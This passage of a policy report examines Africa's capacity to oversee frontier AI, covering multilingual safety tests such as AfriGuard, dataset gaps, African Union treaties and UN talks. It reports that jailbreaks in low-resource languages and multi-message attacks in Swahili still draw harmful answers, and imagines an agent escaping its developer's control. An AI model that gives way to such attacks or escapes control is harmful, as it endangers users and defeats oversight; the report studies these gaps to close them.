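| Language | Requests refused | Published score | Score from the formula |
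|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

With only 14 requests per language, one answer changes the refusal rate by seven percentage points, so the ranking of the four African languages means little. The gap between English and the others is much larger, at five answers or more.

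Two features of the test probably exaggerate that gap. The English requests are blunt, while the others are framed as period drama, folklore or advice to a traditional ruler. A model might have granted more of the English requests if they had been framed the same way. Faruna argues that language matters more than framing, but the comparison cannot separate the two. The test also identifies refusals mainly by English phrases such as "I cannot", so a polite refusal in Yoruba could count as compliance.

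Faruna wrote the requests directly in the four languages rather than translating them from English, so they are closer to what a real user might type. No other native speaker reviewed them independently. The test runs on Inspect, the British institute's open testing software, and Faruna has prepared it for the institute's public collection of tests. If the institute accepted it, evaluators elsewhere could easily use it, and an African researcher would have influenced testing without a seat in any network.

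### A larger test with newer models

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. Many of the researchers belong to Masakhane, a network for people who research African languages. The team produced about 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. An AI model wrote realistic situations for each country, then two safe and two unsafe requests for each situation. Three native speakers labelled every request as safe or unsafe, and others checked the machine translations from English.

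The team scored models from 0 to 100 on how safely they handled these requests and on the quality of their language. The first three models in this table date from 2026 and the last from 2024.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (closed) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
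| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best closed model was almost as safe in African languages as in English, but the gap was far larger for the open models. This is a problem for governments that want to run AI on their own servers to depend less on foreign companies, because the models they can download may be the least safe in their citizens' languages.

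Some of the apparent safety was also accidental. Models often failed to help with harmful requests because their answers were garbled or incomplete, not because they refused. Such a model could become more dangerous as its Swahili or Wolof improved, unless its safeguards improved as well. Faruna's test could also count these failed answers as refusals, because it treats any answer shorter than 20 words as a likely refusal.

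One reason for caution is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the top-scoring model both come from OpenAI, and a judge may favour a model from its own family. The network's institutes chose an unrelated judge in February 2025 for this reason. Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol partly because other judges they tried had blocked some of the unsafe material, and they had people check a sample of its judgments.

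The team also trained a small filter to recognise harmful requests, and it performed about as well as a Google filter more than 30 times its size. A small filter is cheap to run, so an African bank or ministry could use one to screen requests to an open model. Training on the new data also made two small open models respond more safely. African-led teams can therefore test safeguards and help repair them, at least in models that anyone can modify.

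### Which languages are ready for testing

Masakhane researchers have also tried to decide which languages safety tests should cover next. In October 2026, *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues) sorted African languages into four groups based on how much text exists online in each language, how well models translate into it, how many people speak it and whether a country where its speakers live has an AI policy.

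- Fifteen languages are "fully ready", including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo, Amharic and Zulu.
- Ten are "mostly ready", including Xhosa, Twi and Tswana.
- Thirty-three are "emerging", including Wolof, Lingala and Tigrinya.
- All the rest of Africa's more than 2,000 languages need "foundational support". Igala, the language in which Gemini refused least often, is among them.

A language is "ready" if researchers have enough material to build a good safety test for it, whether or not models are safe in that language. The performance figures come from models of 2024 and early 2025. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 81 in English and 67 across 14 African languages on tests of general ability. The policy information is also out of date. It lists Kenya as still drafting a policy, although Kenya adopted an AI strategy in 2025.

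The ranking is a sensible guide for anyone with a small budget, but following it would mean testing the languages with the least text last, and Faruna's results suggest that safeguards may be weakest in those languages. AfriGuard includes Wolof, an "emerging" language, so a determined team doesn't have to wait to test them.

### Harms that the Swahili tests left out

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) warn against treating government tests of AI agents in Swahili as a check on whether models are safe for Swahili speakers. They examined 20 data sets in Hausa, Swahili and French, looking at each language separately instead of at the totals that the creators advertise. They consider the Kenyan part of the agent exercise serious work, but it covered only fraud and data leaks, and none of the six kinds of harmful content that they track: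 hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation.

The February 2025 exercise did little to fill this gap, because its categories were mainly crimes, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking. Onuoha and colleagues found no material on self-harm or sexual content written originally in Hausa or Swahili in any of the data sets. So there is little evidence about how a chatbot will respond if a teenager in Mombasa asks it about suicide in Swahili. AfriGuard appeared two months later and probably helps, since its annotators had to be prepared for both subjects. But its prompts were originally in English, and people in distress may express themselves quite differently in Swahili.

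The joint exercises also relied largely on single requests. In 2023, tricks that used one Swahili message produced unsafe answers about 83 percent of the time, according to research that Onuoha and colleagues cite. By 2026 developers had mostly fixed this, but attacks spread over several messages still produced harmful answers in roughly 42 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model and the language. Testing these attacks would require fluent speakers who can keep up a natural conversation, and Kenya's institute could do this work well.

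### Skill or control

Kenyan staff have written tasks, adapted code, detected faults in models' Swahili answers and helped work out why agents failed. They have not publicly shown that they can set up a model, run a full test and score it. AfriGuard shows that other African researchers can, but its two lead authors are based at a German university, and Kenya's government may be unable to recruit people like them.

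Outsiders also control much of the work. The leaders of the joint exercises wrote the marking guides and ran the main tests. Even AfriGuard depended on companies at almost every stage. It used xAI's Grok 3 to write the situations, partly because other models had refused to produce sensitive ones. The Lacuna Fund and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the data and the training, and Google makes two of the models in the table above. None of this shows that anyone influenced the results, which were unflattering to Google.

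But members other than the leaders also ran tests. France tested another model on its own machines, South Korea tried models of different sizes, and Australia repeated the Mandarin tests. Members with staff and computers could evidently add experiments, and there is no sign that anyone stopped Kenya from doing so. A shortage of computers, or of time for a team of four, is at least as likely as exclusion to explain why it did not. The problem therefore looks easier to solve, at least for open models, than people who stress control suggest.

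Kenya could test that explanation cheaply by repeating the Swahili part of the February 2025 exercise. The prompts and Singapore's testing software are public, and anyone can download both models, so Kenya would not need anyone's permission. The AfroBench team paid about $1,200 to have open models hosted for a far larger test. The institute would run the prompts, mark the answers without seeing the earlier marks, and compare the two sets of results. Japan has already done something similar in Japanese, and Australia in Mandarin.

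If Kenya received the computing power and its results broadly matched Singapore's, lack of skill would not have been the obstacle. If its staff had the computing power and still struggled, training would be the first thing to fund. If the government would not spend a few thousand dollars on the attempt, the main problem would be a lack of political will, as it was in the countries that passed data protection laws and appointed nobody to enforce them.

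A repeat would still use another country's questions. To show that it can work independently, the institute would have to choose its own subject, such as conversations about self-harm in Swahili, and test a leading closed model before release. It would then have to publish the results and test the next version too. Training and computers would help, but the developer would still have to agree to early access.

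## Whether the African Union can pool its members' capacity

Kenya's AI safety institute appears to have about four people working on joint tests, and most African states have nobody. Several states could together fund a shared body with staff, computers and legal expertise that none could afford alone. The AU is the obvious host because all 55 African states belong to it. It has already tried to unite them on data protection, with discouraging results.

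### The Malabo Convention

The AU adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo in June 2014. The treaty, which also covers electronic transactions, commits states that ratify it to bring their own laws into line. It needed 15 ratifications to take effect. The fifteenth, from Mauritania, reached the AU in May 2023, according to Data Protection Africa (2023), and the treaty entered into force a month later, nine years after its adoption.

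A status list from the African Union (2024) shows that 16 states had ratified the Malabo Convention by July of that year, after São Tomé and Príncipe joined in February. Another 13 had signed but not ratified it, so they were not bound by it, and 26 had done neither. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still counted 16 ratifications in October 2025. Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* (2026) puts the number at 20 but gives no source. Even 20 would be little more than a third of the AU's members.

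The treaty has had little measurable effect. Namibia and Mozambique ratified it in 2019, but as of early 2026, according to Tech Hive Advisory, neither had passed a data protection law. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa built some of Africa's most active regulators without joining it. Some governments may have modelled their laws on the treaty, but Cenfri found that most African states copied European rules, so any influence the treaty had is hard to isolate. Critics cited by Youth Democracy Cohort also note that the treaty has no mechanism for monitoring whether states comply.

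### Why large states held back

Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) reports that Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia had not ratified the Malabo Convention as of February 2024. A later Chatham House article attributes this to the treaty's structure. African countries have generally passed separate laws on cyber security and data protection, while the treaty covers both, along with electronic transactions. A government satisfied with its data protection law might therefore have to reopen its cybercrime law to join. National laws also define cybercrime differently and set different standards for evidence and interception.

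Naliaka (2026), in *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*, reports that Kenya's accession was delayed further by a belief that the country's own laws are more modern than the treaty. The cabinet approved accession in 2025, but the National Assembly had still not approved it in September 2026. A policy brief for two campaign groups, Mzalendo Trust and Oxfam Kenya, argues that joining would let Kenya propose amendments to fix the treaty's weaknesses. This is again the argument for early participation, and it is reasonable, though Kenya would have to persuade the other members to adopt its amendments.

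Some of the governments that neglected the Malabo Convention have joined a European alternative, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists seven African states that joined between December 2023 and June 2025. Four of them (Benin, Cameroon, Sierra Leone and Tunisia) had signed the Malabo Convention years earlier, but the AU's 2024 list shows no ratification by any of them.

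The Budapest Convention isn't more popular in Africa overall. Chatham House counted 13 African parties in October 2025, after almost a quarter of a century. But it offers police a practical benefit. Kenya, which also wants to join, would get legal assistance and electronic evidence from 82 jurisdictions, according to Dawan Africa's *Kenya moves closer to joining global cybercrime treaty after public review*. An African AI treaty would probably need to offer a similar benefit, such as access to a shared laboratory or to other countries' test results.

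Slow ratification is a wider problem at the AU. Its *Progress Report of the Ministerial Committee on the Challenges of Ratification* (2025) found that 25 of its 65 treaties had not entered into force. The causes it lists include missing translations, outdated texts, limited consultation and a lack of technical capacity. Delay is especially damaging for AI treaties. If one entered into force today after taking as long as the Malabo Convention, it would have been written before OpenAI released the first GPT model in 2018.

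### The Continental AI Strategy

A strategy avoids this delay because states don't have to ratify it. The AU's Executive Council, in which all member states have a representative, adopted the *Continental AI Strategy* in Accra in July 2024, but no state has to follow it.

According to the OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the African Union's strategy covers 2025 to 2030 and has five aims: to make the most of AI's benefits, build skills and other capabilities, reduce risks, attract investment, and strengthen regional and international cooperation. CIPIT counts 15 recommended actions, which include dealing with differences between national laws so that data can cross borders more easily. CIPIT describes the first two years, which end this month, as a time for research and other early work.

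National bodies would do much of the governance work. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori expect data protection laws to play a key role in regulating AI. If they are right, the African Union's strategy would do little for a country without a working data protection authority.

Funding is another weakness. Channel Africa's *AU ICT Ministers call for accelerated digital investment in Gabon* reports that ministers from AU states, meeting in Gabon in October 2026, called for faster investment in digital strategies. *África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales* (Romero Rams, 2026) reports that they also urged governments to speed up their continental digital commitments. The ministers were discussing digital policy in general, not just the AI strategy, but they would have had little reason to make these calls if the work were on schedule and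 fully funded. The fund that the Lawyers Hub has proposed would help.

By late 2026 the AU's work on AI had mostly produced documents and advisory groups. Seven months after the AU's continental AI strategy, its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, published a second plan, the *Roadmap* (2025), on AI regulation and responsible adoption. The continental strategy may have encouraged some recent national AI strategies, although other governments had probably started drafting theirs before it existed. No AU body is known to test AI models or to employ people to do so.

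In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov examined 99 AU documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and found that most were broader digital policies or communiqués. They suggested that mandates were non-binding, drafts overlapped and coordination was fragmented. The tone became more practical over time. Early texts made grand claims, for example that AI was humanity's last invention. Texts from 2024 named sectors in which states should develop AI strategies and called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

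Turobov thinks the AU's habit of treating missing capacity as a reason to act is a deliberate strategy. On this reading, the AU sets policy before it has the means to carry it out, hoping that a common plan will attract money and lead to new institutions. Some officials may well intend this. But the documents show only what the AU wrote, and they would look much the same if governments made declarations just because they cost less than funding the work.

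Turobov sensibly proposes to tell the difference by checking whether the AU met the strategy's 2025 targets. No published account settles this, and the ministers' appeal in October 2026 is a bad sign. The strategy may have more immediate value in diplomacy. Spiniello sees it as a way for African states to agree on priorities before international negotiations reach their final stages, which requires neither laboratories nor much money.

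### Advisers, networks and their powers

Several other African bodies now deal with AI or data protection across borders, but none has the powers of a regulator.

| Body | Position in 2026 | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Council | Endorsed at a summit in April 2025 | Can advise and coordinate; no known power over states or companies |
| AI advisory group of the AU Peace and Security Council | Five members, one from each AU region, with a mandate from 2024 to 2028 | Advises on AI in governance, peace and security |
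| East African AI strategy | National consultations in February | None until governments adopt the strategy and act on it |
| Southern African group of data protection authorities | Under discussion in February | None yet |
| African Network of Personal Data Protection Authorities | Adopted a roadmap for 2026 to 2030 in May | None of its own; each member enforces its national law |

The Peace and Security Council can impose sanctions on governments that seize power in a coup, but it has no authority over technology companies. According to the Institute for Security Studies, the objectives of the Council's advisory group include setting norms for safe AI, countering disinformation and cyber threats, and using AI to anticipate conflicts. The group's five advisers could help the AU understand these subjects, but they could not investigate an incident in 55 countries.

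The two regional projects are at an early stage. The East African Science and Technology Commission held its Tanzanian consultations with support from the German government, according to Tech Hive Advisory. The commission belongs to the East African Community, whose legislature can pass binding laws, so the commission's strategy could eventually lead to legislation. The southern African states held only a brief session about a group of data protection authorities. They also discussed an annual strategy to increase their joint participation in international work.

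The network of data protection authorities is further along. Twenty-four delegations met in Abidjan in May 2026 and adopted an unusually frank declaration. According to APA News' *Africa adopts five year roadmap for digital sovereignty* (2026), they acknowledged that regulators lack money, independence, technical capacity and practical tools. They welcomed foreign support as long as it does not create new dependence, a condition that Nigeria's training programme with Meta might not meet.

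Only the national laws of the network's members can require companies and public bodies to document how they protect data, so APA News overstates the declaration's power when it writes that the declaration will legally require this. But the next conference must check whether members kept their commitments. The Malabo Convention has no such check, and a check would be just as useful for promises about AI.

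With so many groups, the same few experts may spend their time advising several of them. The African Union's Executive Council has asked for a report on merging overlapping AU structures, as part of a reform process due to report by January 2027. A proposal for another AI body would come at an awkward time, but the AU could use the review to give one existing body a clear mandate and a budget.

### What medicines regulators have managed to share

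The African Medicines Agency is a closer precedent for a shared AI institute than a treaty about national laws is. It is meant to help national regulators check that medicines are safe and effective, which, like overseeing AI, requires specialists many small countries lack.

The AU adopted the agency's treaty in February 2019, and it entered into force in November 2021. The agency got its first director-general in 2025. By February 2026 it had headquarters in Kigali, and 31 of the AU's 55 states had ratified the treaty, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. African leaders were still seeking the remaining ratifications and sustainable funding.

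This is slow for a field that changes as quickly as AI, but much faster than the Malabo Convention, which had only 11 ratifications after seven years. Kenya treated the two very differently. Its parliament approved the medicines treaty in April 2023, about four months after the foreign ministry submitted it (Parliament of Kenya, 2026). The treaty probably won support faster because it covers one subject and its agency offers members a service. The COVID-19 pandemic probably also helped by showing governments how much they depended on other countries for vaccines. An AI institute that offered tests or urgent warnings would have a better chance of winning support than another agreement to harmonise laws.

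The agency is too new to show whether continental inspection works. A smaller southern African scheme, ZaZiBoNa, has a longer record. In 2013 the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing companies' applications to sell medicines together, and other southern African countries joined later. The regulators divide up the technical work, but each still decides whether to allow a medicine in its own market.

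The founders could start without a new continental treaty because existing regulators shared the work and kept their authority. The same arrangement would suit AI. Several countries could share one team of testers, and each could use the results to decide whether its ministries and banks may use a model. However, a government without a working regulator would have nobody to act on the team's findings.

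Other features of medicines regulation would be much harder to copy. A drug company must apply before it sells a medicine, submit evidence and usually pay a fee. No frontier AI developer has to do any of this for an African regulator, so a shared AI institute would start with no evidence to examine and no fees to cover its costs. Conditions on sales could partly make up for this. An approved medicine also stays much the same from year to year, while a developer may replace its model within weeks, so a shared institute would have to repeat its tests far more often than a medicines regulator does.

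### A small group or the whole continent

African police forces have already cooperated without waiting for every AU member. Operation Serengeti 2.0 brought together investigators from 18 African countries and the United Kingdom between June and August 2025. They arrested 1,209 people, recovered $97.4 million and dismantled more than 11,000 pieces of criminal infrastructure, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026). The article, by Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu, concludes that treaties are still necessary but institutions have to be ready to use them.

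Interpol ran the operation and private companies supplied intelligence, so it is better evidence for African cooperation than for African control. It also involved making arrests and pursuing stolen money, which police already know how to do. But AI oversight will need the same ability to act across borders. Interpol's 2026 assessment, based on information from 36 countries, linked AI to 55 percent of reported cybercrime in Africa.

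Skweyiya-Gushu proposes a regular African exercise modelled on NATO's Locked Shields, in which about 4,000 people from 41 countries defended simulated systems in 2026. Police, banks, regulators and phone companies would practise responding to an attack on, say, a regional electricity network or a mobile money service. The exercise could easily include an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control. It would also show, before a real attack, which countries know whom to call.

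For model testing, a shared language may be a better basis for cooperation than a shared continent. Kenya's experience with Swahili tests would also be useful to Tanzania and Uganda. If the three countries split the salaries of 12 testers equally, at an illustrative $80,000 each, the total would be $960,000 a year. Each country would pay $320,000, about 5 percent of the Kenyan data protection office's 2024/25 budget, plus computing costs. Split equally among all 55 AU members, the salaries would cost each less than $18,000, but all 55 governments would have to agree to pay.

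A shared institute could also set its own pay scale. The salary in this example is five times what Kenya's data protection office spends on the average employee, and a national ministry might be unable to offer it without upsetting the rest of the civil service. But the institute might hire the best people away from national regulators, which worries those who think basic regulation should come first. It could reduce that risk by recruiting from universities and among African researchers abroad.

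Small groups have drawbacks too. Central African states with few specialists might find no strong partner nearby, and several groups could waste money repeating the same tests. Neighbours may also distrust one another. Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo both belong to the East African Community, but each accuses the other of supporting armed groups. They might hesitate to share evidence that an AI model can break into government systems, because that evidence could help an attacker as well as a defender. Sharing it with all 55 AU members would make a leak more likely.

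The AU has an advantage where every country needs the same thing and secrecy matters less. It could publish template purchasing rules, collect incident reports and warn all its members about a common fraud. Small states that no coalition had invited would benefit most. The AU can't force governments to buy on common terms, but if they agreed to, it could also negotiate with developers on behalf of a much larger market.

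A coalition of three or four countries is therefore a more promising way to begin shared testing than a continental institute. If Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could not agree to pay for four testers each, a body that depended on 55 governments would be unlikely to do better. The coalition should publish its methods and let other states join, as the southern African medicines regulators did.

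## How much influence African states have in international AI talks

Poor states can join diplomacy more easily than any other part of frontier AI oversight, and African governments have joined in large numbers. But in 2026 the talks open to all of them could not bind any AI developer, while the United States and China, whose companies build the frontier models, discussed oversight with each other.

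### Eight seats on the UN's scientific panel

The UN set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to give every government the same evidence. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. More than 2,600 candidates came through an open call and an independent review, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, count eight Africans on the panel. That is 20 percent of its members, slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population but less than its 28 percent share of UN member states.

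Digital Watch reports that Chinasa Okolo, who co-wrote the proposal for an African task force, said at the New Delhi summit in February that African representation on the panel had exceeded expectations. She works for the UN's digital office, so she has some interest in presenting the panel well, but the numbers support her claim.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). It also warns that many developing countries depend on AI they cannot build, inspect or audit, according to *AI Explained* (allAfrica, 2026).

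African governments have raised these concerns for years, but the concerns' appearance in the report doesn't show that those governments put them there. The panel's African members don't speak for their governments, and many experts elsewhere share the same worries. The panel's co-chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

African governments could have more influence by supplying evidence. The panel plans a brief on how well different governance instruments work, and one of its working groups said it lacked evidence from the global South. Africa's data protection authorities could inform the brief and help fill this gap by sharing their enforcement records.

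### What African states asked for in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) puts the number at more than 170. On either count, some of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation.

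Most countries had three minutes to speak, while heads of state or government and speakers for groups had five. Microphones switched off automatically when the time ran out. The Republic of Congo's foreign minister was cut off before he finished his speech, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day.

Organisations could also send written submissions. One came from the African Observatory on Responsible AI, a research project that consulted experts across the continent, including an official from Uganda's data protection office. The table compares some African requests with the four "areas of emerging convergence" that the meeting's co-chairs identified afterwards, as given in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

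| Who asked | Request | What the four areas contain |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | A say for Africans in designing the rules, and a share in the benefits of their data | A general call for inclusive approaches |
| Eswatini | Protection for children; rules that regulators can audit, with remedies for victims | Child protection, but nothing on audits or remedies |
| Lesotho | Help to turn scattered public records into "AI-ready" data; oversight through existing sectoral regulators | Data and institutional capacity as areas of need, but neither proposal |
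| Algeria | A global agreement, with ways to carry it out and measure progress | Neither |
| Zambia, for a group of states | Shared tools for assessing risks, and shared safety test data | Knowledge-sharing in general |
| African Observatory | A fund for computing power in the global South; red lines, ideally in a global convention; paid travel to meetings | Sustained investment, but no fund, red lines or travel support |

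None of the specific proposals appears in the four areas. The nearest match is an idea raised by Lesotho's deputy prime minister, who said that the main challenge for small developing states was not simply access to AI but the capacity to help develop and govern it. The co-chairs wrote that countries must build "capacity, not access alone". But Costa Rica, the scientific panel, and Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, made much the same point. African states helped build agreement on this idea, but no one of them can be credited with the wording.

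African influence on the compute fund is similarly hard to trace. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced in Geneva that he would soon send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. His advisory body had already recommended such a fund in 2024, long before the Observatory's submission. The Observatory also suggested that the UN publish whose input shaped its final decisions, which would be an easy way to find out whether African submissions have any effect.

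Even complete success in Geneva would have given African states little power over frontier models. According to ITU, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in their written submissions, while most other groups put safety first. Training and computers would help African states use AI and regulate it at home, but would not oblige developers to share test results. Eswatini's demand for auditable rules and Zambia's request for safety test data came closest to frontier oversight.

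Zambia, however, was speaking for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which it leads with China, so its speech did not represent African states alone. The speech urged states to avoid "unilateral economic measures" that break international law, a phrase that suits China's objections to American restrictions on chip exports.

The co-chairs' summary is not binding, and governments did not negotiate it line by line. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Global Network Initiative objects that the UN lacks the authority to turn such discussions into action, and that domestic surveillance was largely missing from the agenda. The Dialogue's future is uncertain. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has three years.

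### Running the negotiation

African diplomats have had more influence over UN texts when they ran the negotiations. Zambia and Sweden led the talks on the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that committed the UN to creating both the panel and the Dialogue. In 2025 Kenya and Albania led the review of the UN's older programme on the information society. Under the resulting text, UN agencies had to map their AI training and fellowships. The agencies presented a list of 623 initiatives in Geneva, only 87 of which involved more than one agency, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A country that leads a negotiation has to be even-handed, but it also writes the drafts and decides which compromises to offer.

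South Africa had a similar advantage as president of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2025. Musoni and Mabika report in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* that South Africa and the AU got the principle of ubuntu, often translated as "I am because we are", into the leaders' declaration. This is a traceable case of an African idea reaching a final text, but ubuntu is a general value and does not require governments or companies to do anything about AI.

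Costa Rica's experience suggests that a small state can have more influence with a precise proposal. Costa Rica and Spain led the process that set up the scientific panel and the Dialogue. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which means making national AI rules compatible on a few basic points. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) takes up the idea and lists what it could cover, such as shared terms, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in many languages. Governments could agree on these without settling their political differences, and African testers already have useful experience of multilingual testing.

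### Summits and invitations

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 were smaller than the UN meeting and involved AI companies more closely. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the AU Commission and several more African states signed that summit's declaration, but Britain and the United States, where most frontier developers are based, refused to.

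The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced the "Frontier AI Commitments". According to the African Observatory, these aim to gather more evidence on how people in the global South use frontier AI, and on how to test it there. African researchers had asked for this, but India, the host, has many languages of its own and had the same interest. No specific African proposal is known to have changed the final text of any of these summits.

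Other meetings in 2026 gave a few African leaders access by invitation:

- Kenya and Egypt joined discussions at the G7 summit in France in June, where the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies met the leaders over lunch. Only the seven members adopted the declarations.
- Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission in July. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its first priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

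A president could use these meetings to ask a developer for early access to a model, but there is no public sign that any has done so.

### Talks without an African seat

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue is bilateral, so no African state takes part. Yet the two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power that the UN panel measured, and an agreement between them could affect frontier models far more than the talks in Geneva.

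Eswatini sent its prime minister to Geneva and Libya sent the head of its presidential council, while the United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office. Chatham House concedes that the UN's effort to link existing AI talks, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", cannot bind the United States or China, but expects it to help other countries make their rules compatible.

An incident channel between two governments also leaves out other countries that an incident might harm. If an American model broke into a Kenyan bank, the announced arrangement would not entitle Kenya to a warning. African governments could reasonably ask both sides to pass on warnings to any state affected. This would be a small burden for the two powers, although they might refuse if a warning revealed a weakness in their own systems.

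China and the United States are also building wider groups. Tanner and colleagues report that in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The American-led Pax Silica, a group focused on supply chains for chips and AI, gained ten partners in June, none of them African. China's organisation may be easier for African states to join, but joining could make it harder for them to act as a bloc.

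### Whether early agreement can bring influence

Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires* describes three powers whose digital rules spread abroad. The United States relies on its companies, China on state direction and industrial strength, and the European Union on regulation. Spiniello objects that in this account, other countries appear mainly as recipients of what the three produce. She asks how the AU could influence norms even though others control the infrastructure, agendas and concepts.

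She argues that African states' influence depends largely on when they coordinate. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy and earlier AU texts on data and free expression let them do so before the final stages of a negotiation. A bloc can still influence which subjects a text covers early on, but by the end delegates are mostly arguing over wording.

Spiniello's mechanism is plausible, but it works only if delegations use the common position. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warned days before Geneva that African states would otherwise keep negotiating one by one, and recommended that they insist on the AU's framework. They did so only in part. Libya invoked a "unified African position", and Lesotho endorsed the African Group's statement. But in the transcript, Libya, Lesotho, Eswatini and Algeria did not mention the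 Continental AI Strategy by name, and the four asked for quite different things.

The Lawyers Hub's 2026 report on cooperation between Africa and Europe is more pessimistic. According to iAfrica's (2026) summary, 39 African countries have working data protection authorities, up from fewer than ten in 2015. The summary adds that this has not brought meaningful influence over global AI rules. The main example is the European Union's AI Act. African states had no part in writing it, but complying could cost an African company that sells a high-risk system in Europe more than €400,000.

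The example is better evidence of Europe's market power than of a failure of African regulation. The European Union wrote a law for its own market, and no foreign government had a vote. The report also cites Africa's absence from OECD bodies, but most OECD members are rich countries, and having a good data protection authority doesn't qualify a state to join. iAfrica says that these bodies set binding standards, although the OECD's AI principles are not binding.

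Spiniello's account of how the AU could gain influence is compatible with the Lawyers Hub's account of how little African states have so far. The record to date supports the Lawyers Hub. A good test of Spiniello's argument would be whether a later agreement included a demand that African states had agreed on in advance and that no other group was making.

### Small delegations

Neither CADE nor EEAS breaks down attendance in Geneva by country, so it is unclear how many people African states sent or how many had technical training. The schedule itself was a problem for small teams, because the Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and the UN's forum on the information society were all under way in Geneva on 7 July, and one official could not have followed all three. Another large AI conference began in Shanghai ten days later.

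Keeping the same representatives across talks is also difficult. Kenya sent the same envoy, Philip Thigo, to the testing network's launch and to New Delhi. This lets him build knowledge and contacts, but Kenya could lose much of both if he left. The Global Dialogue's move to New York creates a similar risk for any government that relied on diplomats in Geneva, unless those diplomats brief their colleagues well.

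Travel costs and visas keep out many of the outside experts who could help. The African Observatory wants the UN to fund travel and hold working sessions in African cities, and CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* includes a request for help with visas. Delegates also lack evidence to bring. Okolo said in New Delhi that when she searched databases of AI incidents for "Africa", she got results for "African American".

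### What African climate negotiators achieved

African states have faced the problem of small delegations before, in the UN climate talks. They have negotiated there as a bloc, the African Group, since 1995. The group assigns experienced negotiators to particular subjects, and they speak for all its members, so a country with three delegates doesn't have to send someone to every meeting.

The group has changed both the procedure of climate talks and the text of an agreement. In Barcelona in November 2009, its members refused to continue with other parts of the talks until rich countries discussed their targets for cutting emissions, and the chairs gave the subject more time. In 2013 the group proposed a global goal on adapting to climate change, and two years later Article 7 of the Paris Agreement established one. The AI talks have no comparable case of an African proposal reaching the final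 text.

The victory was incomplete because the goal in the Paris Agreement included no sum of money, and governments did not agree on more detailed targets until 2023. The group has also repeatedly failed to win formal recognition of Africa's "special needs and circumstances", partly because other developing countries objected. The group seems to do better with demands that other regions can share.

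Large delegations are no substitute for this kind of organisation. Nigeria registered more than 1,400 people for the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, about as many as China, but most of them were not there to negotiate.

Acting as a bloc can therefore make up for small delegations, at least where governments need one another's agreement to adopt a text. Africa's refusal in Barcelona worked because the talks could not easily continue without the African states. The Global Dialogue is not negotiating a treaty that a bloc could delay, so the same tactic would achieve much less there.

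### Britain's proposal for the G20

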